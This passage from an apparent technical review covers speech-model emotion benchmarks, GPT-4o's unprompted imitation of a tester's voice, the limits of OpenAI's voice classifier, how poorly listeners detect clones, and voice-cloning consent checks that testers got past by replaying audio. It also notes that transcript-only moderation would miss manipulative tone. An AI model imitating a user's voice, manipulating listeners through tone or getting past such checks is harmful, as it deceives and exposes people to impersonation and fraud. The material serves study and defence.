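MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen3-Omni conveyed emotion somewhat better when asked for it directly. Listeners identified the intended emotion in 23 per cent of MiniCPM-o 4.5's speech when the model had to infer the emotion, and in 37 per cent when the request named it. For Qwen3-Omni, the figures were 17 and 22 per cent. Guessing among six emotions would give 17 per cent.

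Kim and colleagues also trained probes to read the intended emotion, accent or timbre from activations. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the probes could read this information as far as the speech decoder. In Qwen3-Omni, they read it easily in the Thinker but did no better than chance in the Talker. Kim and colleagues suggest that closer connections between hidden states may help, which fits the design of Qwen3-Omni, whose Talker no longer receives the Thinker's text representations. But a connection alone is not enough, because the Talker in Qwen2.5-Omni does receive them and the 7-billion-parameter version of that model did little better, with a speed difference of 0.8 words per minute.

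### Following an explicit request

*StyleBench* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models adjust their delivery over a three-turn conversation. The user asks for the same answer each time, but with progressively more or less emotion, speed, volume or pitch. Only five of ten open models stayed relevant enough over several turns to go on to the style tests. For speed and pitch, the table shows how often the first request worked and, when it did, the average size of the change. For anger, it shows how often each of the two requests worked.

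| Model | Speed: success (%) | Speed: change (%) | Pitch: success (%) | Pitch: change (%) | Anger: first request (%) | Anger: second request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 50.0 | 9.5 | 55.0 | 4.5 | No response | No response |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 48.8 | 13.7 | 46.3 | 5.6 | No response | No response |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.5 | 8.4 | 52.5 | 5.5 | 23.1 | 13.8 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 77.5 | 19.4 | 68.1 | 7.6 | 50.6 | 36.9 |
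| Kimi-Audio | 81.9 | 29.9 | 61.9 | 10.1 | 68.8 | 15.6 |

A success rate near 50 per cent probably means the model has no control. Speech varies a little from one attempt to the next, so even if the request had no effect, the speech would change in the requested direction about half the time. If so, only GLM-4-Voice and Kimi-Audio could control their speed. Kimi-Audio's success rate for anger fell sharply on the second request because its first change was already strong, leaving less room for another.

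People judged the emotional changes because the classifier emotion2vec was unreliable for this purpose. Its confidence often rose above 0.95 and stayed there, so it couldn't distinguish mild anger from strong anger. Several of the steering experiments described earlier relied on the same classifier.

In *WavBench*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o Audio, on explicit requests for a speaking style and on conversations in which the model had to work out a suitable style for itself. They used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. When the user asked for a particular emotion, GPT-4o Audio produced it 95.5 per cent of the time, Qwen3-Omni 90.0 per cent and Kimi-Audio 50.3 per cent. In four-turn conversations with no such request, the style of the models' speech scored 1.04 to 1.25 out of 10, while the content of their replies scored 4.4 to 4.9.

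Qwen3-Omni's 90 per cent in WavBench is hard to reconcile with the 22 per cent that listeners gave it in OmniACBench after an equally direct request. The most likely explanation is that OmniACBench gives the model a neutral sentence to read, while WavBench lets it choose its own words. "That's wonderful, I'm so pleased for you!" suggests happiness even in a flat voice, so a judge that considers the words may label it happy.

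*TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that following a style command shows that a model can render a style, but not that it can choose one without being told. It cites a hand-over failure in the EchoMind benchmark, where models could detect a cue in the user's voice without adapting their replies to it.

### Detecting the user's tone

*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, November 2026) tested how well several commercial models perceive frustration in a voice. The researchers prepared 353 questions and tasks, each in four versions that combined neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice. They asked eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, to ignore the words and label the voice as neutral or frustrated.

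When the wording was neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1 per cent of the frustrated voices as frustrated. Ten people judged a sample of short excerpts correctly 65.3 per cent of the time, while the models scored between 48 and 50 per cent on the same excerpts. Seven of the eight models could detect stronger emotion, recognising acted anger in at least 73 per cent of recordings. The frustration in this test was subtle, so the results don't show that the models would miss an obviously upset user.

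Luo and colleagues then trained probes on the two models with open weights, one of which was Qwen2.5-Omni. Given a neutral and a frustrated version of the same task, probes on the models' audio encoders identified the frustrated one 67 and 69 per cent of the time. At the position where each model begins its answer, accuracy fell to 61 per cent in one model and to 54 per cent, close to chance, in the other. A model can therefore encode a cue that it does not report, so asking it to name the tone is an incomplete test of perception. The study measured whether the models' answers were correct, not how their replies sounded.

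*SPEARBench* (2026) compares the emotion in spoken questions with the emotion in the replies. Human replies tracked the questions in valence (how positive the emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how assertive it sounds). The models' replies mostly tracked valence alone. A model can partly match valence by choosing suitable words, so even the valence result may overstate how well the model adapts its voice.

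### One Thinker, five Talkers

Replacing one component while keeping another fixed can narrow down where a failure occurs. In *EmoOmni*, a single Thinker gave the same text and written delivery instructions to five speech systems serving as Talkers. The test used Chinese video clips, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the results from 0 to 2.

| Talker | Emotional fit of the speech | Relevance of the content | Match to the delivery instructions |
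|---|---|---|---|
| Llasa-3B | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.30 |
| VoiceSculptor | 1.64 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| EmoOmni-Talker | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.57 |
| Seed-TTS 2.0 | 1.70 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.81 |

Since the text and instructions were the same, the Talkers probably account for most of the differences. The scores for following instructions suggest that some Talkers failed to produce a style they were given. But Llasa-3B scored 1.61 for emotional fit even though it can't take delivery instructions, so most of that score must come from something else, probably the words.

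The scores for content also rose from 1.71 to 1.79, although every Talker spoke the same text. Clearer pronunciation may explain part of this rise. The judge may also have scored content higher when it preferred the voice. If so, its scores for emotional fit could also reflect more than emotion.

EmoOmni also tested the reverse, giving four different Thinkers the same Talker. Emotional fit ranged from 1.05 to 1.87, a much wider spread than between Talkers, and 20 human raters ranked the four systems in the same order. This doesn't show that the Thinker controls the tone of voice, because each Thinker wrote different words as well as different instructions.

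The test provides little evidence about the route from Thinker to Talker in the Qwen-Omni models. EmoOmni argues that passing emotion through hidden states loses detail, but the Talkers in its comparison received only written text and instructions. Testing the argument would require giving one Talker the same intended emotion, once as hidden states and once as written instructions, and comparing the speech.

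### Weaknesses of model-based judges

Audio models are convenient judges because they can score thousands of replies, but they rely heavily on the words. In the frustration study, Luo and colleagues told the models to judge only the voice, but frustrated wording still raised the share of recordings the models labelled as frustrated by 41 to 75 percentage points. *EmoS* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave high scores to replies that made sense but had an unsuitable tone.

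Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, designed a way to find out why a judge fails. They recorded the same words in two tones and wrote a suitable reply for each. The judge is given one of the recordings and chooses the better reply. In separate tests, it names the emotion in the recording, and chooses the better reply when the emotion is given in writing. A judge that fails only at naming the emotion has trouble perceiving it. A judge that names the emotion correctly but chooses the wrong reply, even when the emotion is given in writing, cannot identify which reply is suitable.

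Miller and colleagues also found that a judge could pass a separate test of each skill and still choose the wrong reply when it had to combine the two. Some judges did well when given both recordings to compare but much worse when given only one, which is how judges are usually used. A judge validated on easy comparisons could therefore still give a benchmark unreliable scores.

People also found some of these judgements difficult. On single sentences, seven independent listeners chose the intended reply 54 to 72 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On longer conversations, in which the correct reply depended on when the user became frustrated, four independent listeners scored 88 to 94 per cent. Some of the disagreement between a judge and the answer key on single sentences may therefore come from unclear recordings or from replies that would suit either tone.

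Even a judge that assessed tone perfectly would need to score it separately from other qualities. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports how natural the voice sounds separately from how the agent behaves, because an agent can sound natural but fail to deal with the user's problem, or handle a hostile caller well in an unnatural voice.

### Learning prosody from audiobooks

One possible reason for hand-over failures is that ordinary speech tokens make it hard for a language model to learn how prosody relates to meaning. *PROSODYLM* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by writing the prosody out explicitly. Its model, ProsodyLM, receives the text of a sentence followed by a description of how the speaker said each word. Five tokens per word give the average length of its speech sounds, the range, middle value and slope of its pitch, and its energy. Other tokens give the pauses between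 words.

Qian and colleagues trained a Llama text model with 8 billion parameters to predict the next token in about 30,000 hours of audiobooks, without training it on any specific prosody task. For comparison, they trained versions that used tokens from Mimi or GLM-4-Voice in place of the prosody tokens. The table shows differences in average F0, probably in hertz, between speech that should be high-pitched and speech that should be low-pitched.

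| Tokens | Text names a high or low voice | Description of a character implies it | Earlier speech by two characters sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimi | 1.9 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 5.5 | −3.4 | 1.6 |
| Word-level prosody | 18.5 | 21.9 | 47.9 |

In the middle test, for example, the text describes an excited little fox without mentioning its voice, and the model has to infer that the fox would speak in a high one. This ability to match delivery to meaning emerged from next-token prediction alone. ProsodyLM also learned to use pitch to correct misunderstandings, as people do. In "No, I said Isabella pushed the chair forcefully!", a reply to someone who thought she had dragged it, the model raised the pitch of "pushed" and lowered the pitch of the words after it.

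ProsodyLM's ability to recognise emotion was more limited. When a sentence was spoken sadly, the model was about 22 per cent more likely to describe the speaker as "sad", but the increases for "happy" and "angry" speech were only about 1 and 2 per cent. The version with Mimi tokens showed an increase of about 17 per cent for "sad", so those tokens also conveyed some emotion to the language model.

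The comparison shows that explicit prosody tokens are easier to learn from with this amount of training, but a model might still learn the same skills from codec tokens with more data. GPT-4o, which had far more training, produced a pitch difference of 115 when the text named a high or low voice.

ProsodyLM's format also has drawbacks. The text of each sentence comes before its prosody tokens, so the model has the whole sentence available when it sets the pitch of the first word. That helps with emphasis, but a live assistant would have to finish writing each sentence before it could start speaking it. The tokens also leave out voice quality. If the speaker of "I just bumped into my ex" sounded hoarse from crying but kept a normal pitch, pace and loudness, the tokens would not record the hoarseness.

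## Cloning and emotional influence in deployed systems

While testing GPT-4o before its release, OpenAI found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) calls these instances rare but gives no count. In a clip OpenAI published, the model shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice like that of the red teamer, a tester who looks for failures.

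OpenAI doesn't explain the cause, but the model's design suggests one. A single network handles incoming and outgoing audio, so the user's speech is part of the sequence the model continues. The model's assigned voice seems to enter that sequence in a similar way, since OpenAI mentions a voice sample in the system prompt. If so, GPT-4o gets its voice through something close to zero-shot cloning, and the user's speech acts as a second, more recent reference recording. The model then has to match each voice to the right speaker. If it lost track of whose turn it was, it might well continue the user's sentence in the user's voice.

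OpenAI used three safeguards. It allowed only preset voices, created with voice actors. It trained the model on example replies spoken in the voice from the system prompt. It also added a separate output classifier that checks the speech as the model generates it and ends the conversation if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset.

### What the output classifier settles

The classifier compares the output audio with the approved voice and doesn't use GPT-4o's internals, so it can detect a wrong voice whatever caused it.

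Its recall, the share of wrong-voice samples it caught, was 1.0 in English and in other languages. Its precision, the share of flagged samples that had the wrong voice, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. The test samples included other preset voices, human recordings and clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of samples, which is needed to interpret the recall figure. If a classifier misses none of *n* samples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 per cent confidence), so perfect recall on 300 samples is compatible with a miss rate of about 1 per cent. OpenAI also counts only "meaningful" deviations but doesn't say how different a voice must be to qualify.

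Precision depends on how common wrong voices were in the test. With *π* for the share of wrong-voice samples, *R* for recall and *F* for the share of correct samples that the classifier wrongly flags,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

If half the test samples had the wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the correct ones. At that rate, if only one live conversation in 10,000 went wrong, the classifier would cut off about 417 normal conversations for every real failure. But if wrong voices were already that rare in the test, it would cut off only one normal conversation for every 24 failures. We therefore can't work out from precision alone how often normal conversations are cut off. OpenAI does say the system ends more non-English conversations than necessary.

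The method also requires a list of approved voices. A cloning service has no such list, because its customers are supposed to bring new voices. Anyone running a downloaded model can also leave the classifier out. Even in ChatGPT, the classifier stops an unapproved voice only after the model has started to produce it.

To prevent the model from slipping into the user's voice, a developer would need to know which internal state determines whose voice the model uses. Researchers could look for that state with activation patching. They could take a conversation in which the model slipped, copy in activations from a normal run, and find the earliest point at which this restored the preset voice. A developer could then monitor that state and correct it before any sound came out, instead of ending the call.

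### Whether listeners hear a clone as the speaker

Deliberate impersonation depends first on whether a clone sounds like the person it imitates. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone 220 people. They played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning that some voices might be artificial. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked 1,290 listeners the same question about 100 public figures, using clones made with Cartesia Sonic 3, another commercial system. The table shows how often listeners answered "same".

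| Pair of recordings | Barrington and colleagues (median listener, %) | Tang and Groh (average, %) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, two real recordings | 100 | 69 |
| One person, one real recording and one clone | 83 | 59 |
| Two different people, both real | 11 | 26 |

The two studies' results are closer than they appear from the raw figures. In the first, the clone's result falls 81 per cent of the way from "two different people" to "the same person" (72 of 89 percentage points). In the second, it falls 77 per cent of the way (33 of 43 points).

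The choice of recordings probably explains the difference in overall level. Tang and Groh took their clips from separate interviews and podcasts, so even the real pairs differed in microphone, room and mood. When they took both clips from one recording, listeners answered "same" 91 per cent of the time. The speakers in the other study recorded themselves answering prompts, probably in one sitting. A scam call is more like the harder task of comparing separate recordings, since the victim compares the voice on the phone with a memory.

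Most of the listeners were also judging strangers' voices. Even with public figures, they picked the right name in only about 22 per cent of trials. Research cited by Tang and Groh found that people who know a voice are less likely to mistake it for two different speakers. A relative might therefore notice small errors in a clone, but might also be more willing to blame them on a cold or a bad line.

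Tang and Groh then compared the listeners with eleven speech models, using each to measure how similar the two recordings in a pair were. The best model explained 61 per cent of the variation in listeners' answers that any model could have explained. A model with a 12 per cent error rate in matching recordings to their true speakers predicted listeners' answers as well as models with error rates below 2 per cent. Accent may partly explain the mismatch. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments with cloned voices in which a difference in accent influenced whether people thought two recordings came from the same speaker.

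A safeguard built around speaker similarity could therefore fail with human listeners. If engineers removed only the internal features that a speaker-recognition model responds to, the voice might still fool a friend of the speaker. To learn which features change who listeners think is speaking, engineers would need to steer those features and play the results to people who know the speaker.

### Telling generated speech from real speech

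A listener who thinks a voice sounds familiar may still suspect it is artificial. Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 people and asked whether each clip was real. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked listeners the same question about 40 human voices, 40 clones of those voices and 40 voices invented by ElevenLabs. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged speech from 138 systems.

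Accuracy can mislead here, because a listener who calls everything human gets every real voice right. A standard measure of the ability to tell the two apart is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where *H* is the share of real voices that listeners call human, *F* is the share of generated voices that they call human, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A value of 0 means no ability, and 1 corresponds to about 69 per cent correct for someone with no leaning either way. The values below come from the average shares in each experiment.

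| Experiment | Listeners | Real voices called human (%) | Generated voices called human (%) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 300 | 67 | 39 | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | 62 | 58 | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones mixed with invented voices | 50 | 72 | 70 | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, invented voices | 50 | 81 | 41 | 1.1 |
| Müller and Choong, 138 systems | 1,768 | 64 | 29 | 0.9 |

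In Lavan and colleagues' study, listeners could barely distinguish cloned voices from real ones, though they did much better with invented voices. The way the researchers prepared the clips may have made the clones harder to spot. They gave ElevenLabs about four minutes of speech from each person, regenerated clips with obvious faults, and removed breaths and other noises from every recording, including the real ones. A scammer could take similar care with a prepared message, but probably not in a live conversation. In Barrington and colleagues' test, longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge.

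Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Listeners identified generated speech about as well as before (71.2 per cent, down from 72.9), but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. They conclude that people have become more suspicious but no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have led listeners to catch more fakes, and they caught slightly fewer. On the measure above, their ability to tell real speech from generated speech fell from 1.2 to 0.9. The two games also used different recordings, both real and generated, which may account for some of the change.

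Listeners recognised 76.8 per cent of speech from flow-matching systems as fake, 65.9 per cent from language models that predict codec tokens, and 61.3 per cent from commercial services. An automatic detector was 94.5 per cent accurate overall, but its accuracy fell to 83.7 per cent on the codec-token models. The system categories are rough, since the flow-matching group included CosyVoice, which also has a speech-token model.

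People do no better when the clips sound like scams. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the openings of fraudulent calls about bank accounts, taxes and prizes. The listeners were right only 37.5 per cent of the time. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "ums" into the scripts for both human and artificial voices. Two people recorded all the human clips, so the result may partly reflect how those two read aloud. The artificial voices were stock voices, not clones of anyone the listeners knew.

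Practice helps listeners only a little. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after each clip, scored 67 per cent in their first five rounds and 71 per cent after more than 15 rounds. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices but did not make their judgements more accurate.

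### Impersonation and consent checks

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that a political consultant, Steven Kramer, had the audio made for $150 with ElevenLabs, which then offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. Kramer was fined $6 million and later faced criminal charges, and the telephone company that carried the calls was fined $1 million. Müller and Choong cite another 2024 case, in which fraudsters obtained $25 million through a video call with faked participants. Because the fraudsters also used video, the case doesn't show what a cloned voice could have achieved alone.

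The total cost of voice cloning is much less certain. The AI Downside's *AI Voice-Cloning Scams* (2026), an article on an anonymous blog, cites a US Federal Trade Commission figure of about $3.5 billion lost to impostor scams in 2025. That figure includes scams with no artificial voice, so it can't serve as an estimate of losses to cloning. Those losses would be difficult to count separately because victims may not know whether the voice they heard was a clone.

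Cloning services can try to stop impersonation by checking that the speaker has agreed to be cloned. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six services lacked basic safeguards. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the testers cloned an employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

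The other two services had stricter checks. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reports that the testers got around this by playing existing audio from a computer. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, which is harder to fake. However, an impersonator can clone the voice on a less strict service, generate the statement there and submit it to Descript, so weak checks at one service reduce the protection that stricter services can offer. These tests date from early 2025, and the companies may have changed their checks since.

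Platforms can also search uploaded content for clones. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, September 2026) reports that YouTube has added voice matching to the system it uses to find deepfakes of its creators. Such checks don't protect someone on a telephone call. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection tools analyse a recording afterwards and that checking every call live would raise privacy problems.

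A hosted service could also block protected voices inside the model, but its engineers would have to know every route that carries a speaker's identity from the reference recording to the output. In CosyVoice 2, for example, the reference reaches both the speech-token model and the decoder, so blocking one route might leave a recognisable voice. Speaker unlearning, which aims to make a model unable to reproduce a particular voice, faces the same difficulty.

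### Loneliness and emotional dependence

A voice can also influence people without imitating anyone. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested whether talking to ChatGPT affects users' wellbeing differently from typing to it. Their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), analysed 981 people who used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice.

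The table shows the estimated difference between each voice and text at the end of the trial. The estimates adjust for participants' starting scores, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 |

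All six differences are small and favour voice. If the coefficients are in points on each scale, the largest is about 0.15 standard deviations, since emotional dependence had a standard deviation of 0.73 after the first week. The advantage shrank as people used the chatbot more. With longer daily use, participants who had the neutral voice socialised less with other people and showed more problematic use than those who typed.

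Adjusting for time spent makes these results harder to interpret. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. If an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking for longer, the adjustment removes that harm from the estimate. The researchers also did not assign people to light or heavy use, so people who were already withdrawing from others may have chosen to talk more.

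The trial also didn't isolate the sound of the voice, because the instructions for the engaging and neutral voices changed what the model said as well as how it said it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report, adds that automated classifiers found more emotional cues in the text model's replies than in those of either voice, and that participants assigned to voice could still type. The trial therefore compared three versions of a product, and a warm tone might have a different effect if the words stayed the same. The companion report also notes that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study.

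### Persuasion by voice

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's spoken persuasion on more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race. Participants heard a recorded message from GPT-4o or a human, or held a conversation with one of them, and then stated a hypothetical party preference. GPT-4o's recordings shifted opinion 78 per cent as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65 per cent as much as human conversations. A week later, GPT-4o's effects were close to zero, at 0.8 per cent for conversations and −0.72 per cent for recordings.

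OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as low for voice and slightly higher for text, but it used different methods for the two, so the ratings don't show that speech is less persuasive than writing. The test also dates from 2024, and newer models may be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that newer models outperformed skilled human persuaders, but it tested them only in writing. It warns that spoken conversation differs from text in many respects, so its results don't show how persuasive newer models are in speech.

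Evidence on tone itself comes mainly from a small experiment in Mandarin. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 36 people used a simulated voice assistant to shop and answer questions. An authoritative voice raised the share of people choosing a target product from 2.9 to 61.7 per cent. In the question-answering task, it raised the share choosing the targeted false information from 22.7 to 77.3 per cent.

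These effects are very large, and there are reasons to doubt that they would carry over to ordinary use. The participants were 22.6 years old on average, the researchers recruited them through personal contacts, and the shopping was simulated. If the assistant used the authoritative voice only for the target option, that option may have attracted attention simply because it sounded different. The authoritative voice was also noticeably rougher than the neutral one, though its average pitch was only 10 hertz lower, so listeners may have reacted partly to its timbre as well as its prosody.

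Lavan and colleagues asked listeners to rate their first impressions of voices on a scale from 0 to 100. Listeners rated clones as slightly more dominant than human voices (49.4 against 44.0) and invented voices as much more dominant (58.1 against 40.4). They also rated invented voices as a little more trustworthy (57.9 against 53.8). The study did not measure choices, so it does not show whether these impressions affect what people buy or believe. There is still little direct evidence that an assistant's tone can manipulate people.

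Steering vectors could provide a cleaner test. Researchers could generate the same sentences in the same voice, vary only the urgency or warmth, and measure decisions that involve participants' own money. Steering can also change the voice or garble words, so they would have to check the audio.

Current safeguards would probably miss manipulation through tone. OpenAI's moderation system for GPT-4o checks a transcript of the speech, which would be the same whether the voice sounded calm or desperate. An inspector could read the system prompt to see whether a company had asked for the desperate tone. If nobody had asked for it, the inspector would need to know whether the model changes its tone when a user seems lonely, frightened or about to end the conversation. The inspector could test this directly by keeping the model's words fixed, patching in its internal representation of a different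 user mood, and checking whether the tone changes.

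## Removing a speaker from a model

Data-protection law in Europe and California lets people ask a company to delete their personal data, including their voice. A company could respond by deleting the person's recordings and retraining its model. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with VoiceBox, a flow-matching text-to-speech model, and ten people from its training data. Speaker similarity between these people and their clones averaged 0.708 before the deletion and 0.687 after retraining. The similarity fell so little because a zero-shot model can imitate voices that were not in its training data.

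Speaker unlearning therefore has to add something to the model so that it responds to one voice differently from all others. Simple ways of doing this cause a lot of damage. When Kim, Kim and colleagues reversed the training signal for the ten speakers, the model became worse at imitating everyone. When they trained it to make its output for those speakers as different as possible from the original model's, it learned to produce noise.

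### Training towards random voices

The better method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), trains the model to generate speech in a different voice each time it is given a forgotten speaker's recording. A fixed change to the voice would be easier to undo. If the model always raised the pitch, for example, a user could lower it again.

The training needs examples of the same sentence, with the same timing, in many other voices. No such recordings exist, so the original model makes them. VoiceBox normally fills in a masked stretch of a spectrogram using the text and the surrounding audio. If it receives only the text, it speaks in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. Each training step for a forgotten speaker works like this:

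1. Take a recording *x<sup>f</sup>* of the speaker and its transcript *y*.
2. Give a frozen copy of the original model only the transcript. It produces speech *x̄* in a random voice.
3. Give the model in training the transcript and the recording with a stretch masked out.
4. Train it to fill the gap with the matching stretch of *x̄* instead of the speaker's own speech.

With *X*<sub>0</sub> for the starting noise, *X<sub>t</sub>* for a point on the line from *X*<sub>0</sub> to *x̄*, and *v* for the model's predicted direction, the loss on the masked stretch is, apart from a small constant,

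$$L_{\text{forget}} = \big\lVert (\bar x - X_0) - v(X_t,\, y,\, x^f_{\text{unmasked}}) \big\rVert^2.$$

VoiceBox's ordinary training continues for all other speakers, with loss *L*<sub>retain</sub>. The total loss is 0.2 *L*<sub>retain</sub> + 0.8 *L*<sub>forget</sub>. Forgotten speakers supply about a fifth of the training samples, so the unequal weights probably give the two losses similar influence.

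Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU), an alternative that takes less computation, joins a recording of the speaker to be forgotten to a recording of someone else and trains the model to produce the other person's part. The table compares the methods after ten speakers were removed. The retained speakers were not in VoiceBox's training data.

| Method | Similarity: forgotten | Similarity: retained | Word error rate (%): forgotten | Word error rate (%): retained |
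|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Reversed training signal | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Output pushed away from the original's | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2 | 5.2 |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Real recordings of two different people had an average similarity of 0.09, with the middle half of pairs between 0.02 and 0.17. TGU's output was therefore about as different from the forgotten speaker's voice as many other people's voices are.

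The number of speakers removed made little difference to TGU. Similarity for forgotten speakers was 0.164 with one speaker removed, 0.159 with three and 0.169 with ten, while similarity for retained speakers stayed between 0.624 and 0.631. With SGU, similarity for retained speakers fell from 0.586 to 0.523 as the number removed rose from one to ten.

### Measuring randomness with spk-ZRF

Low similarity doesn't show that the replacement voices are random, so Kim, Kim and colleagues introduced a measure called speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting (spk-ZRF). For each test sentence *i*, they take the speaker embedding of the unlearned model's output and convert it into positive numbers that add up to 1, called *p<sub>i</sub>*. They do the same for the original model's output from the text alone, which gives *q<sub>i</sub>*. With *m<sub>i</sub>* for the average of the two,

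$$\text{spk-ZRF} = 1 - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac12\Big[D(p_i \,\Vert\, m_i) + D(q_i \,\Vert\, m_i)\Big], \qquad D(p\,\Vert\, m)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{m_j}.$$

A score of 1 means that the two outputs have the same embedding in every sentence.

Suppose the original model has only two random voices, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and uses them equally often. An unlearned model that also picks between them at random will match the original half the time, with a divergence of 0. The rest of the time the divergence is 0.278, using base-2 logarithms. The average is 0.139, so the score is 0.861. A model that always uses one voice halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), has a divergence of 0.073 every time, so it scores 0.927.

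The model with one fixed voice gets the higher score, although spk-ZRF is supposed to reward randomness. The measure compares each output with a random voice but never compares the outputs with each other. Its values also changed very little in the experiment. For forgotten speakers, the original model scored 0.846 and TGU 0.871, although TGU had cut speaker similarity by three-quarters. A plot of the speaker embeddings is better evidence of randomness, because TGU's outputs for different forgotten speakers were mixed together instead of clustering by speaker.

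### Steering away from a voice at run time

TruS steers the model's activations whenever someone asks for a blocked voice, without changing the weights. Lee, Shin and Lee built it for F5-TTS, another flow-matching model, in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026). TruS needs only one recording of the person who has opted out.

1. In advance, average the activations for 30 retained speakers at each layer and each step of generation. Call this average *P*.
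2. When the model starts to imitate a blocked speaker, take the activation *X* at the same layer and step, and find the direction from the average to the speaker, *S* = (*X* − *P*)/‖*X* − *P*‖.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between *X* and *P*. Select the layers where it is less than one standard deviation above the average for all layers. Within those layers, select the steps where it is below the layer's own average.
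4. At the selected places, apply the formula that EmoSteer-TTS uses to erase an emotion, with a strength of 1.2 and no rescaling:

$$X' = X - 1.2\,(X\cdot S)\,S.$$

For example, if *P* is (3, 1) and *X* is (3, 4), then *S* is (0, 1) and *X*′ is (3, −0.8). The activation moves past the average speaker to the other side.

The table shows the results for ten speakers from F5-TTS's training data and ten from outside it.

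| Speakers | Similarity: F5-TTS | Similarity: TruS | Word error rate (%): F5-TTS | Word error rate (%): TruS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36 | 3.25 |
| Not in the training data | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03 | 3.26 |

TruS worked equally well on both groups, but it removed only 27 per cent of the similarity, compared with 76 per cent for TGU on VoiceBox. Choosing the layers carefully contributed little to this reduction, since steering every layer gave similarities of 0.462 and 0.491.

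Lee, Shin and Lee also tested whether TruS preserves emotion, using acted speech from CREMA-D. Emotional similarity between the output and the reference recording, measured with emotion2vec, barely changed (0.732 without TruS and 0.723 with it). But F5-TTS hardly captured these voices even without TruS, so there was little identity to remove. Speaker similarity was 0.217 without TruS and 0.131 with it. A fairer test would use emotional recordings that the model clones well. Lee, Shin and Lee say that TruS also preserves prosody, but they did not measure pitch or timing.

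### Cost, coverage and similar voices

TruS needs no training, while TGU took 430 hours on two graphics cards when Lee, Shin and Lee rebuilt it for F5-TTS. TGU also performed much worse on F5-TTS than on VoiceBox. Similarity for forgotten speakers fell only to 0.510, and similarity for retained speakers fell from 0.678 to 0.549. Either TGU's performance depends on the model or the rebuilt version needed more tuning.

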